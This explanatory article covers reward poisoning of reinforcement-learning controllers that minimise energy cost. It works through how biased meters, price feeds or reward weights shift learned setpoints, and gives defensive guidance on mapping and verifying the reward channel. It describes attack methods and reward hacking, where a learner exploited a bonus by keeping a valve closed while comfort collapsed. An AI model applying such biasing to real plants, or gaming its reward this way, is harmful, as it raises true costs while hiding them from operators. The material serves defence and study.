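# Reward poisoning of reinforcement-learning controllers that minimise energy cost

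## Energy controllers that learn from a reward, and how the reward can be corrupted

Reward poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the feedback a learning controller trains on, in order to change what the controller does. The controllers covered here run cooling plants, buildings, batteries, processors and radio networks, and they learn by trial which settings use the least energy. They use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program receives a numerical reward after each action and comes to favour the actions that bring high rewards. In energy control, the reward is usually the cost with its sign reversed, so a cheap hour scores higher than an expensive one. It is calculated from meter readings, sensor readings and price data. Someone who can bias those inputs can change what the controller learns without sending a command to a fan or a valve.

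### How a cooling controller learns

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a controller for data-centre server rooms where air-cooling units blow cold air between the racks. Each unit has a fan and a valve that admits chilled water. Every five minutes the controller receives a *state*, about 80 numbers covering temperature and humidity in the aisles, air and water temperatures at the units, and the power draw of the servers. It responds with an *action*, a fan speed and a valve opening for every unit (22 numbers in a room with eleven units). The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*. Many other controllers choose only a *setpoint*, a target value such as a supply-air temperature, and leave conventional control loops to hold it by adjusting the fans and valves.

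The *reward* is the number the controller receives after each action. The controller learns to maximise a discounted sum of all future rewards, in which each step counts slightly less than the one before. Zhan and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so at five-minute steps a reward nearly six hours away counts half as much as an immediate one. Because later rewards count, a controller can learn, for instance, to cool a building before the price rises.

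Many algorithms do this by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, a review of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning control, give the simplest rule for updating it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

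Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, γ is the discount factor and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The reward is the only term that distinguishes a low-cost outcome from a high-cost one. If r is too high after some action, the estimate for that action rises, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will pick it more often. The next time the controller passes through an earlier state that leads to s, the inflated value enters that state's estimate too.

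An online learner makes such updates while it runs the plant. An offline learner makes them beforehand, using a fixed log of past operation. Engineers then install the finished policy, which is called frozen because it no longer changes. False rewards can reach an online learner at any time during operation, but they can reach an offline learner only through its training log.

### Where the reward comes from

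A typical reward for energy control has two parts:

r = −(price × metered energy) − weight × (limit violations)

In Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues' version for buildings, the price is the tariff in force, the energy is the plant's electrical power multiplied by the length of the decision interval, and the violation is the total number of degrees by which the zones fall outside their comfort bands. Suppose the plant draws 30 kW for a quarter of an hour at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour, and one zone is half a degree too warm. With a weight of 1 per degree, the reward is −1.50 − 0.50 = −2.00. If the power meter reads 20% low, the reward becomes −1.70.

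The price in the reward comes from a data feed, the energy use from a meter, and the temperatures from zone sensors. The comfort limits and the weight are stored in a configuration file. These sources, the network links and the code that combines the values make up the *reward channel*, which is everything between the physical outcome and the number the learner receives.

The inputs to the reward vary from system to system, and so does the exposure to corruption. In *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026), Butt, Huang and colleagues trained a battery controller on three months of records from a campus building. Its reward depends on the electricity price, the power the building buys or sells, and penalties for charging or discharging beyond the battery's limits. The prices came from a platform outside the building, so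 the reward could be wrong even if the meter were trustworthy.

The reward for Zhan and colleagues' data-centre controller is calculated from fan speeds, valve openings and temperatures, not from metered energy. It subtracts the cube of each fan's speed, because fan power grows with that cube, and the valve openings, as a stand-in for the cost of chilled water. It also subtracts two penalties that rise smoothly as temperatures in the cold aisles and at the units' outlets approach and pass their thresholds. Forged temperature records would therefore alter the policy at the next training run, while forged electricity-meter readings would distort only the reported savings.

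Poisoning exploits differences between an operator's *tracked metric* and *true objective*. The tracked metric is the figure that the operator reports and optimises, such as metered cost or power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The true objective is the low real cost that the operator wants, taking into account comfort, service quality and equipment life.

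### Two systems and their results

Zhan and colleagues tested their controller in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. They trained it without a simulator, on 20 months of logs from one room and 15 months from the other, about 320,000 records in all. The operator let them control four cooling units at first, then six, then every unit in the room. Over more than 2,000 hours, the controller cut the ratio of cooling-unit energy to server energy by 14 to 21% compared with the conventional controllers, and the cold aisles stayed below their temperature limit.

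The upper end of that range deserves some caution because it compares runs in October and November with two days in May. A better-matched test ran each controller for two weeks, one directly after the other, and the learned policy used less cooling energy at every level of server load. The percentages cover only the air-cooling units, not the chillers or pumps, although the researchers did check that pump frequency and water temperature stayed steady when the new controller took over. In the first room, the air-cooling units drew roughly 25 kW and the servers about 550 kW, so the saving was about 5 kW.

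Their policy stays fixed between training runs, but the design allows engineers to collect fresh logs every few months and retrain. The new policy would learn from any false records in those logs.

*AGFT* (Ye, Zhang and Tang, 2025) continuously learns how to set the clock frequency of a graphics processor that serves a language model. A lower frequency saves power but slows the responses, and the best compromise shifts with the traffic. The reward r is inversely proportional to the measured energy-delay product, which is energy multiplied by response time. AGFT is a contextual bandit, a simple reinforcement learner that considers only the immediate reward of each choice. It describes the current traffic by seven numbers x, such as the count of running requests, and for each frequency it keeps a running total b, to which it adds r·x after every use of that frequency. AGFT uses this total to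 predict the frequency's reward, so a false reward keeps distorting the prediction until enough later rewards outweigh it.

AGFT was tested on one processor with a replayed sample of real traffic, and it settled after about 14 minutes. During that time, the wait for the first word of a response was 57% longer than normal. In the remainder of the 20-minute window, AGFT used 44.3% less energy than the default settings, and the wait was 9.3% longer. The saving was 30.9% in a 12-hour run, which is a better guide to sustained use.

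To learn faster, AGFT permanently discards any frequency whose average reward falls below a threshold in the early rounds, and it can do this after only three samples. If the discarded frequency is in the lower part of the range, AGFT also discards every frequency below it. A few bad readings at start-up could therefore remove good settings, and later accurate readings would not restore them.

### How many installed controllers still learn

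Controllers of this kind are still rare outside simulation. Wang and Hong found in 2020 that 11% of reinforcement-learning studies on building control had reached a real building, and Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues (2026) rely on that figure. *Reinforcement learning for HVAC control in intelligent buildings*, a review of work since 2019, reports a share of 23%. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, also covered controllers that plan with an explicit model of the building. Only 4% of the 2,892 papers they reviewed described field work, and they found no widespread industry adoption of either method.

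These figures are shares of published studies, so they are a poor guide to the number of buildings. Commercial products may be more common than the literature suggests. *Reinforcement learning for control and optimization of real buildings* (Kannari, Wessberg and colleagues, 2025) found that such products are on the market but that long-term studies of them are lacking. There is also little published evidence from beyond buildings. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) counts very few studies of real industrial deployment, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes field applications as rare and mostly poorly documented across a range of sectors, including building control.

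The risk of poisoning depends on how many installed controllers continue to train, which is a smaller number still. There appears to be no proper count, and the nearest substitute is a comparison of systems in one paper. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes installed controllers as typically trained offline, frozen, and retrained from the cloud. Of the five earlier systems in its table, two had run in real deployments, both with frozen policies, and one of those two was periodically retrained. A third learned online, but in a laboratory. The paper's own system learns every night from a hotel's records, but so far it has only logged advice for 104 cooling units without moving a valve. These six systems are only a selection, and some research pilots do learn online in occupied buildings. Still, an installed controller today is most likely to be exposed to poisoning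 when it is next retrained.

A false reward can still affect some controllers after training stops and the policy is frozen. The agent that Ali and colleagues built takes its last twenty states, actions and rewards as input to each decision, so a false reward among them could change its next action.

### Poisoning, hacking, false observations and faults

An operator who finds a learned controller behaving oddly has several explanations to separate, and they call for different repairs.

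In *reward poisoning* an attacker changes the rewards that reach the learner during training. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of radio-network control, models an attacker who waits until the learner is doing well and then reverses the sign of the reward or shrinks it, so that good actions look harmful. Other attackers want the controller to adopt a particular policy, called the *target policy*. The *attack budget* limits how much an attacker may change the rewards, per step or in total. Attackers can also corrupt other parts of training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists attacks that change the action on its way to the equipment and attacks that change how the environment responds.

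*Reward hacking* does not require an attacker. The measurements are correct, but the learner exploits a flaw in the reward formula. Ali and colleagues met the problem while designing a reward for chilled-water valves. A bonus for using less energy than a target rewarded the controller for keeping the valve closed while comfort collapsed, which securing the meters would not have prevented. The researchers set the bonus to zero.

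With *falsified state observations*, the attacker forges the readings the policy uses to choose its next action. This works immediately, even against a frozen policy, but tends to stop working when the forgery stops, whereas a poisoned policy stays bad until someone retrains or replaces it. The two attacks overlap when the same sensor supplies both the state and the reward. In Zhan and colleagues' system, the cold-aisle temperatures are used in both, so a forged temperature could distort the current decision and, through the log, the next training run.

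The last explanation is an innocent *sensor fault*, such as a meter that drifts or a cable that works loose. For the learner it can be indistinguishable from an attack. If the power sensor on one of a plant's two chillers slips and reports half the true draw, that chiller appears to use less power than it does, and the controller shifts load onto it even if it is the less efficient machine. An intruder who halved the same reading in software would produce the same rewards, and the learner would arrive at the same policy, because its update rule does not depend on why r is wrong.

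Faults and attacks differ mostly in their pattern over time. An attacker can wait until the controller is performing well and keep the false readings plausible, while a loose cable produces errors without regard to either. Protections built for faults may therefore fail against a patient attacker. Ali and colleagues note that a continuously learning model treats a bad reading as a bad training example, so they limit how far any single reading can move their temperature forecaster. They expect the next genuine reading to push it back. This works for a brief glitch, but not when the next thousand readings carry the same small bias, whether from a drifting meter or an intruder. A *ground-truth audit*, which checks the true objective with measurements that do not pass through the reward channel, can expose the error in both cases, but finding the cause requires a separate investigation.

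A search of research preprints found no confirmed case of reward poisoning against an installed energy controller. The search did not cover news reports, and operators may have unpublished incident records. The lack of cases is also weak evidence of safety, because few controllers keep training after installation and a poisoned meter reading can be mistaken for a meter fault. The attacker in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* is also hypothetical, and is generously assumed to know both the learning algorithm and the environment it learns in.

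## How a biased reward lowers the reported cost and raises the true one

A controller can raise a site's energy use while the site's efficiency figure improves, even without tampering. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total to computing energy, and the fans inside the servers count as computing equipment. Warmer supply air lets the chillers and the room's air handlers work less, but the server fans then spin faster to keep the processors cool. Their extra electricity increases the ratio's denominator, which makes the site look more efficient.

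At a hypothetical site, computing equipment draws 1,000 kW and everything else draws 300 kW, so the PUE is 1,300/1,000 = 1.30. The operator then lets the rooms run warmer. The computing equipment now draws 1,070 kW and everything else 260 kW, so PUE falls to 1,330/1,070 = 1.24 even though the site's total draw has risen by 30 kW. With the computing equipment at 1,070 kW, PUE stays below 1.30 as long as the other load is under 321 kW, so the ratio would improve even if the cooling plant drew 20 kW more than before.

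The industry has known about this for years. AIwire (2012) described a paper by the Green Grid, the industry group that promoted PUE, in which servers drew more power in warmer air while PUE went down. The paper did not advise operators to exploit the effect, but a controller that learns by trial to lower PUE could learn to do so without advice, because the warm settings would earn higher rewards.

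### Measurements of the PUE effect

Tradat, Khalili and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison and Evaluation of Different Monitoring Methods in a Data Center Environment*, tested 242 servers in an enclosed cold aisle at Binghamton University. They first matched the airflow to what the servers drew in. Raising the supply air from 72 to 78 °F (22 to 26 °C) then cut the yearly cooling bill by $2,030 but added $703 for the server fans, about a third of the apparent saving.

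They also ran the aisle with too little air, as happens when an operator slows the room fans to save energy. At 78 °F, the server fans then used 10% of the computing power, compared with 6% when there was enough air. PUE was 5.6% lower than in the properly supplied aisle, but the improvement shrank to 1.8% under tPUE, a variant that takes fan power out of the denominator. The gain was therefore real, but PUE overstated it about threefold. The researchers measured the power of the room's blower but calculated the figures for the chiller and the server fans.

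Whether the total rises depends largely on the cooling system. *Is Hot IT a False Economy?* (Clement, Burdett and colleagues, 2022) tested six server configurations in a wind tunnel with inlet air between 20 and 30 °C. Under load, the servers drew up to 2–6% more power at the warm end of that range without doing more work. Some fans turned 50% faster, which takes about 3.4 times the power because fan power grows with the cube of speed. One low-power server was hardly affected.

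Clement and colleagues then put these measurements into a simulated London data centre with 700 racks and raised its setpoint from 21.6 to 28.6 °C. With direct-expansion units, which cool the room's air with refrigerant, the extra server energy often cancelled the saving in cooling. With water-cooled chillers, total energy use always fell. On these results, a London operator who raised the setpoint to lower PUE would also lower total energy use with chillers, but might not with direct-expansion units. When the researchers moved the simulated site to hotter climates, the additional heat from the servers sometimes outweighed what the chillers saved.

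ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, a page of US government guidance, gives an example of a larger reversal. An operator raises the inlet air from 79 to 84 °F (26 to 29 °C), which cuts cooling energy by 10% but increases computing energy by 20%. Total consumption rises by 8%, or 80,000 kWh. These figures fit a site that used 600,000 kWh for computing and 400,000 kWh for cooling, whose PUE would have dropped from 1.67 to 1.50. The example is illustrative and probably extreme. A 20% rise is well above any measured in the wind tunnel, and Clement and colleagues cite industry data in which a common class of server reaches that rise at 35 °C, the top of its allowable range.

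*Experimental Analysis of Server Fan Control Strategies* also combined wind-tunnel tests with calculations for a data centre cooled directly by outside air, and confirmed that total power can be higher when PUE is lower.

Liquid cooling removes most of the fans, but the effect remains because warmer coolant makes the chips hotter, and hotter chips leak more current. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, combined measurements of graphics-processor power with a model of liquid cooling in 57 cities. With evaporative cooling, total energy was lowest when the water entered the racks at 31 °C in Hong Kong and at 21 °C in San Francisco. The cooling system's share of PUE kept improving above both temperatures. San Francisco's optimum is lower because its mild air already provides most of the cooling without chillers, so warmer water saves little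 there. The researchers expect better chip cooling to weaken the trade-off in future hardware.

Some learning controllers have a reward that omits the extra power servers draw in warmer air. Chauhan's *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* describes an agent meant to minimise the air handlers' fan power and chilled-water power while keeping every server inlet below 27 °C. In a simulated data hall, the agent let the hottest inlet warm from about 24 to 27 °C, and PUE on a busy day fell from 1.35 to 1.27. If the servers' own consumption stayed the same, total energy fell by 5.9%. If warmer air raised that consumption by 2%, the saving was 4.0%, and a rise of 6.3% would have erased it. Some saving probably remained, since the inlets warmed by only about 3 °C, but the results listed for the test include cooling energy and PUE, not total electricity.

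The margin can be smaller than that. In the first of Zhan and colleagues' two server rooms, the learned policy saved about 5 kW at air-cooling units that served about 550 kW of servers. An increase of less than 1% in the servers' draw would cancel that saving. Total power therefore needs its own measurement, though this calculation is not evidence that such an increase occurred. *DCcluster-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for scheduling work across several data centres, simulates the effect by having server fans speed up as the inlet air warms. A controller trained on total power there would be penalised for the extra fan power it causes.

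### When the weights hide a cost

PUE misplaces one cost. A reward made of several weighted terms can include every cost and still make one of them almost invisible.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, re-ran a learned controller that decides how many copies of an online service to run and how large to make them. Its published cost puts a weight of 0.90 on meeting the service's performance targets, 0.09 on the computing resources used and 0.01 on reconfigurations. In simulation under normal conditions, the learned policy made roughly 1,500 reconfigurations in each test window, compared with 56 for a simple threshold rule. If each reconfiguration counts as one unit, the difference adds only about 14 units to the weighted cost.

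The threshold rule was already ahead by 99 units on the published cost, though the paper's results table gives 86 for the same comparison. When the researchers raised the weight on reconfigurations to 0.30, its lead grew to 487. The threshold rule won under every weight they tried, so the published weights here hid only the size of its lead. Khilji and colleagues recommend reporting service violations, reconfigurations, overload and delays separately.

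This comparison of weights involved no attacker. The researchers also tested adversarial changes to what the learned policies observe, but they did not test reward poisoning. The comparison matters for energy control because a cooling plant has costs of the same kind. A compressor that starts sixty times a day wears out sooner than one that starts six times, but a reward based only on energy and comfort gives those starts no weight. Someone who can edit the weights in a configuration file could create such an omission without tampering with a meter.

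### How a tilted meter moves the setpoint

An attacker who biases a measurement can produce the same gap between the reported and the true cost on purpose. The simplest case has a single setpoint x, such as a supply-air temperature. Let x* be the setting with the lowest true cost, and J* that cost. Near the optimum, a smooth cost curve looks like a parabola:

J(x) = J* + (k/2)(x − x*)²

The constant k describes how sharply the cost rises on either side. The meter now under-reports by an amount that grows as the setpoint moves up, at a rate of g per degree. The learner therefore sees

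R(x) = J* + (k/2)(x − x*)² − g(x − x*)

It settles where R is lowest, which is where the slope k(x − x*) − g equals zero:

x = x* + g/k

Putting this value into both formulas gives the two costs:

true cost = J* + g²/(2k)
reported cost = J* − g²/(2k)

Suppose J* = 100 kW, k = 2 kW per degree squared and g = 4 kW per degree. The setpoint rises by 2 degrees. The dashboard shows 96 kW while the plant draws 104 kW.

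| Setpoint relative to the true optimum | True draw (kW) | Error in the meter (kW) | Reported draw (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1° | 101 | +4 | 105 |
| 0° | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| +1° | 101 | −4 | 97 |
| +2° | 104 | −8 | 96 |
| +3° | 109 | −12 | 97 |
| +4° | 116 | −16 | 100 |

A learner can reach the +2 degree setpoint by trial and error, without knowing these formulas. It starts at the true optimum, where the meter reads 100 kW. When it raises the setpoint by half a degree, the plant draws 100.25 kW but the meter reads 98.25. Warmer air appears to save energy, so the learner continues. At +2 degrees the meter reads 96.00, and moving half a degree in either direction raises the reading to 96.25, so the learner stops. An engineer who checked the meter at the original setpoint would have found no error, because the bias is zero there.

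The attacker doesn't have to know the best setpoint, because a bias that is zero at some other temperature has the same slope g and still moves the learner by g/k. Changing the zero point only shifts the dashboard readings by a constant. If the bias were zero one degree below the optimum, the dashboard would show 96 kW at the old setpoint and 92 kW at the new one, while the plant would still draw 100 kW and then 104 kW.

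The hidden cost grows with the square of the bias's slope, g. Halving g to 2 kW per degree halves the shift to 1 degree and cuts the hidden cost to a quarter, 1 kW. A given bias raises the hidden cost more when the true cost curve is flatter, because the setpoint moves further before the rising true cost offsets the bias. If k were 1 instead of 2, the same bias of 4 kW per degree would move the setpoint by 4 degrees and waste 8 kW.

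A bias of this shape can come from a fault as well as from an intruder. In the earlier example of a plant with two chillers, the power sensor on one of them read half the true draw. The error in the plant's total then depended on how much load the controller gave to that chiller, which biased the comparison between settings. Leaving server power out of a cooling reward creates a bias of the same form. If the servers draw 4 kW more for each degree of warming, the omission produces exactly the reported curve in the table.

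The directions of the two changes do not depend on the parabola. The true cost cannot fall below J*, since J* is its minimum. The reported cost cannot end above J* if the meter is correct at the old optimum and the learner finds the lowest reported value. The equal size of the changes, however, is specific to a parabola combined with a straight-line bias.

### False readings and earlier decisions

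In the setpoint example, each choice has an immediate cost and no later effects. Many energy controllers make decisions whose benefits come hours later, so a false reading in the afternoon can change what they do at dawn.

Suppose a building can pre-cool itself in the early morning for €3, which lowers the afternoon's cost from €10 to €5. Pre-cooling is then cheaper, at €8 a day instead of €10. Now suppose the meter starts to read €3 low on afternoons when the chiller runs at full power, which happens only without pre-cooling. A day without pre-cooling then appears to cost €7. A learner trained on these readings will stop pre-cooling, even though every morning reading is correct. The reported cost falls by €1 a day, while the true cost rises by €2.

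The update rule for Q(s, a) passes the false saving back to earlier actions. Once the false readings have raised the estimate for an afternoon without pre-cooling, the next update raises the estimate for skipping pre-cooling too.

The policy takes time to change. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and no discounting, the afternoon estimate starts at −10 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards −7 with each false reading. It passes −8, the value of the pre-cooling plan, after 11 readings. The morning estimate lags behind and passes −8 only after 23 days with false readings, when the policy changes. The learner receives false readings only on days when it skips pre-cooling. If it skips it on one day in twenty, 23 such days take about fifteen months. A learner that trains on stored records could change sooner because it can use each false reading many times.

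Discounting makes the effect weaker for earlier decisions. With the discount factor that Zhan and colleagues use, a false saving of €1 adds about €0.89 to the value of a decision that leads to it one hour later. A false reading therefore affects more decisions in controllers that plan further ahead. Ye and colleagues' AGFT considers only the immediate reward, so a controller like it avoids this spread, but a false reading still distorts the choice it is making.

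### Distortions that leave the best policy unchanged

An error in the reward can make the dashboard badly wrong without changing which policy earns the most reward.

A *constant offset* adds the same number c to every reward. Over an infinite horizon with discount factor γ, this raises every policy's total discounted reward by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, every policy gains 100c, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking also stays the same over a fixed number of steps. A meter that always reads 5 kW low understates consumption in every hour, but the error doesn't change which settings earn the most reward.

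The argument fails if the controller's actions decide how long an episode lasts. For example, a training episode might end when a room reaches its target temperature, with a cost of 2 for each step until then. An offset of +3 added to the reward turns each step into a gain of 1. The learner can then earn the most reward by keeping the room from ever reaching its target.

*Positive rescaling* multiplies the whole reward by a number above zero. This multiplies the value of every policy by the same number, so it again preserves the ranking. A faulty power meter, however, scales only the energy term, which can change the ranking. Suppose a room kept x degrees warmer than ideal costs €(10 − x) per hour in energy, and the reward also subtracts a discomfort penalty of x²/2. The best choice is x = 1, with a combined cost of 9.50. If the meter reads 20% low, energy savings count for less relative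 to comfort, and the learner chooses x = 0.8. The reported cost drops to 7.68, almost a fifth below the true cost, which rises by only 0.2% to 9.52. In the earlier table, a much smaller drop in reported cost came with a 4% loss, because that error changed steeply with the setpoint.

Multiplying the reward by a negative number reverses the ranking of policies, so the worst becomes the best. The attacker in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, the radio-network study, uses such reversals and also shrinks the reward. Shrinking the reward uniformly would not change which policy is best, but shrinking it only for good performance penalises the actions that produced that performance.

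*Potential-based shaping* is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a long run, each state's Φ enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. The two cancel after discounting, and all that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which no later action can alter. This holds over an endless horizon as long as Φ stays within bounds.

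For example, let Φ be 10 when a cold-water tank is full and 0 when it is empty, with γ = 0.99. Filling the tank adds a bonus of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 to the reward. Emptying it at the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9.9, so the cycle earns nothing extra. If the bonus for filling came without the matching penalty for emptying, the learner could collect it repeatedly by filling and emptying the tank needlessly.

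An error that depends only on something the controller cannot influence is harmless for a similar reason. A meter that reads 5 kW low on hot days lowers every policy's reported cost by the same total, since no policy changes the weather. If the meter instead reads 10% low on hot days, the error grows with the energy used on those days, which the controller does influence. Running the plant in hot hours then looks cheaper than it is.

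Reward errors do damage when they change the difference in reward between the controller's options. When two actions have the same later consequences, a learner compares r(a) + b(a) with r(a′) + b(a′), where r is the true reward and b is the error. If b is the same for both actions, it cancels out, but if b favours the worse action by more than the difference in true reward, the learner chooses that action. An attacker can cause this by raising the reported reward for a bad setting or lowering it for a good one.

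These rules concern the best policy in principle, but an error that looks harmless under them may still affect a particular algorithm. AGFT, for example, discards some clock frequencies early. If its threshold for doing so is a fixed number, an offset that lowers all rewards equally could make it discard the best frequency, even though that frequency still has the highest reward.

### Where the worked example stops applying

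The parabola has one variable, but Zhan and colleagues' controller sets 22 at once. The calculation extends to many variables if a matrix K replaces k and a list of slopes replaces g. The settings then shift by K⁻¹g, the true cost rises by ½gᵀK⁻¹g, and the reported cost falls by the same amount. Settings can now influence one another. Take a second setting y, measured like x from its optimum, and let the true cost be 100 + x² + xy + y². The meter under-reports by 4x as before and has no error that depends on y. The learner now moves x up by 2.67 and y down by 1.33, and the hidden cost is 5.3 kW instead of 4. An investigator who looked only at y would see no reason for its shift.

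Real cost curves also have steps and limits. A plant may start a second chiller at a certain load, and a processor offers a fixed list of frequencies. When the options are discrete, a small bias may have no effect, while a slightly larger one makes the controller switch options. Suppose the best option draws 100 kW and the next best draws 104 kW. A bias of less than 4 kW in favour of the second does not change the choice, but a larger one raises the true power draw by the full 4 kW. A hard limit can cap the damage. If an independent safety rule had stopped the setpoint in the example at +1 degree, the plant would have drawn 101 kW while the dashboard showed 97 kW, provided the rule used a thermometer the attacker could not reach.

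The derivation also assumes that the learner converges. A learner that keeps experimenting moves around the false optimum and uses extra energy as a result. If this movement had a standard deviation of 1 degree, the average true draw in the example would be 105 kW and the average reported draw 97 kW. A frozen policy would not change until its next training run, and a learner with little data might stop anywhere between the true and false optima.

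Finally, the example holds the weather and the load constant. In a working plant both change from hour to hour, and those changes can hide a loss of 4 kW in 100. How long it takes to detect the loss therefore depends on how well an audit accounts for changes in weather and load.

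## Tracing the reward signal from meter to learner

A false reward can enter at any point between the plant's equipment and the learner. To find those points, an operator can start at the line of code that calculates the reward and work backwards. A variable in that line may come from a database field, which a gateway fills with meter readings. Each variable traces back to a physical sensor, an outside supplier or a manually entered number. The operator then follows the reward forwards, from the calculation into the stored records and then into training.

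For each link, the operator writes down who owns it, who can change its value, and what independent quantity should agree with that value. People other than the owner may have access, as when a contractor keeps a remote login to a building's gateway. Two quantities are independent only if no single device, network connection or password lets someone alter both, so comparing two meters that report through the same gateway cannot expose an intruder in that gateway.

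Some inputs are easy to overlook because they are settings rather than instruments. On a large circuit, a power meter measures a scaled-down copy of the current and multiplies it by a ratio that the installer entered. If that ratio is half what it should be, the meter reports half the true power even though the hardware works. The system clock determines which hour's price applies to each reading. The code also needs a rule for missing readings. If it fills gaps with zeros, cooling appears to cost nothing whenever a message is lost.

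The map should also mark the readings that the policy uses as part of its state. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, changed the demand and renewable-generation inputs of trained voltage controllers by no more than 5%. These changes pushed a simulated grid outside its safe range without any interference in training.

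The operator can test the finished map by recalculating one stored reward by hand from the listed inputs. If the numbers differ, either the map lacks an input or something has altered the reward.

### Official guidance on mapping control systems

Government agencies recommend similar inventories for *operational technology*, the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, including building automation. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and other partners issued guidance on keeping a definitive, up-to-date record of how such systems fit together.

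CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, assumes that an intruder is already inside the network. It favours building an inventory by listening to network traffic, because an active scan can knock an old device offline. This inventory covers systems, hardware and software, but a reward map also has to include prices, formula weights and training files.

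NIST, the US standards institute, has published a short set of immediate security steps for building control systems. It is also revising its main reference, Stouffer, Pease and colleagues' *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), and expects to release a draft for comment later in 2026.

### A map for a cooling plant

The table maps a hypothetical plant whose reward is the negative of its electricity cost, minus a penalty for warm server aisles. The owners will differ from site to site.

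| Link | Owner | Who can change its value | What should agree with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meters on chillers and pumps | Site operator | Electricians, the meter's maker, anyone who can edit its scaling ratio | The utility's meter after subtracting other loads; the chiller's heat balance |
| Temperature sensors | Facilities team | Maintenance staff, anyone who can reach the probe | A second probe; the inlet sensors built into the servers |
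| Tariff feed | Electricity supplier or price platform | The supplier, the firm that connects the feed | The contract or published price, hour by hour |
| Gateway | Site operator | Network administrators, contractors with remote access | Readings taken at the meter's own display |
| Data store | IT department or cloud provider | Database administrators, any program with write permission | The meter's running total of energy |
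| Reward code and settings | Controller vendor or data team | Developers, automatic updates, anyone who can edit the configuration file | A separate calculation from the same readings |
| Stored training data | Data team | Data engineers, data-cleaning scripts | The number and content of the original records |

The running total in the data-store row should rise over a day by the sum of that day's five-minute readings. If someone lowers readings in the gateway or the database, a checker who reads the total at the meter itself will find that the sum is too low. The comparison will not reveal a wrong scaling ratio, because that affects the readings and the total equally.

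### What a signed reading proves

Meters usually protect readings in transit with a signature, a short code calculated from the message and a secret key. The receiver can then tell whether someone without the key created or altered the message. The message also needs a timestamp or counter, or an intruder could record a genuine low reading and resend it later.

Many plants lack this protection. MeriTalk, a news site on US government technology, quotes CISA's guidance of February 2026, which found that many operators still use old industrial protocols without basic authentication or integrity checks. Secure versions have existed for more than two decades. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* adds that the operators CISA interviewed wanted message signing, but often chose simpler measures over features that needed extra licences, new infrastructure or complicated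 procedures. Many operators also assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything. A plant can protect readings from alteration by signing its messages, without also encrypting them to keep them secret.

A valid signature identifies the sender of a reading but doesn't prove that the reading is true. If a current sensor slips or a thermometer sits beside a warm pipe, the device signs the wrong number. An intruder who controls the device can make it sign any number, because the device holds the key. If an old meter sends unsigned readings to a gateway that signs them for the rest of the journey, the signature can't reveal changes made before the readings reached the gateway.

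The same difference between a forged message and a compromised sender appears in mobile networks. In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) studied open radio access networks, which connect equipment from different makers through open interfaces. Base stations report measurements such as data rates to a controller, which adjusts the network within 10 milliseconds to a second. An attacker can intercept and alter the reports, or take over a base station and send false ones. Signing the reports would expose alterations, but not false reports from a captured base station that still has its key.

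The reports support six control functions, including energy saving, in which the controller switches cells off when the network can do without them. False reports could lead it to switch off cells that people are using. The researchers rated the severity as high based on their own judgement, without attacking a working energy-saving function.

They did test a detector, using three hours of reports from an emulated network with 50 user devices. They replaced some reports with artificial values that were 20–50% higher on average, and trained a neural network to recognise them. Its detection rate ranged from 62% to 99%, and was higher when the values were more inflated and when it could examine a longer sequence of reports. These results may not carry over to other kinds of falsification. The tampering also targeted a controller in operation, not in training, though false reports would corrupt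 the reward of any controller that learned from them.

### Second meters and heat balances

Checking whether a meter reading is correct requires another measurement. Two meters on the same circuit can show that their readings disagree, but not which meter is wrong. With three meters, the middle reading is still usable if one fails, but identical meters can share a software flaw or a wrong scaling ratio.

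The utility's meter is harder for an intruder in the plant to reach, but it usually measures the whole site's power. At the 1,300 kW site in the earlier PUE example, a 1% tolerance between the utility's meter and the site's own meters would be 13 kW. The false meter in the setpoint example was wrong by only 8 kW when the learner settled, which is within that tolerance.

Temperature and flow sensors allow a different check. A chiller moves heat from the chilled water to the condenser water, which carries it outside. Nearly all the electricity the chiller uses also ends up as heat in the condenser water, so

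chiller power ≈ heat added to condenser water − heat removed from chilled water

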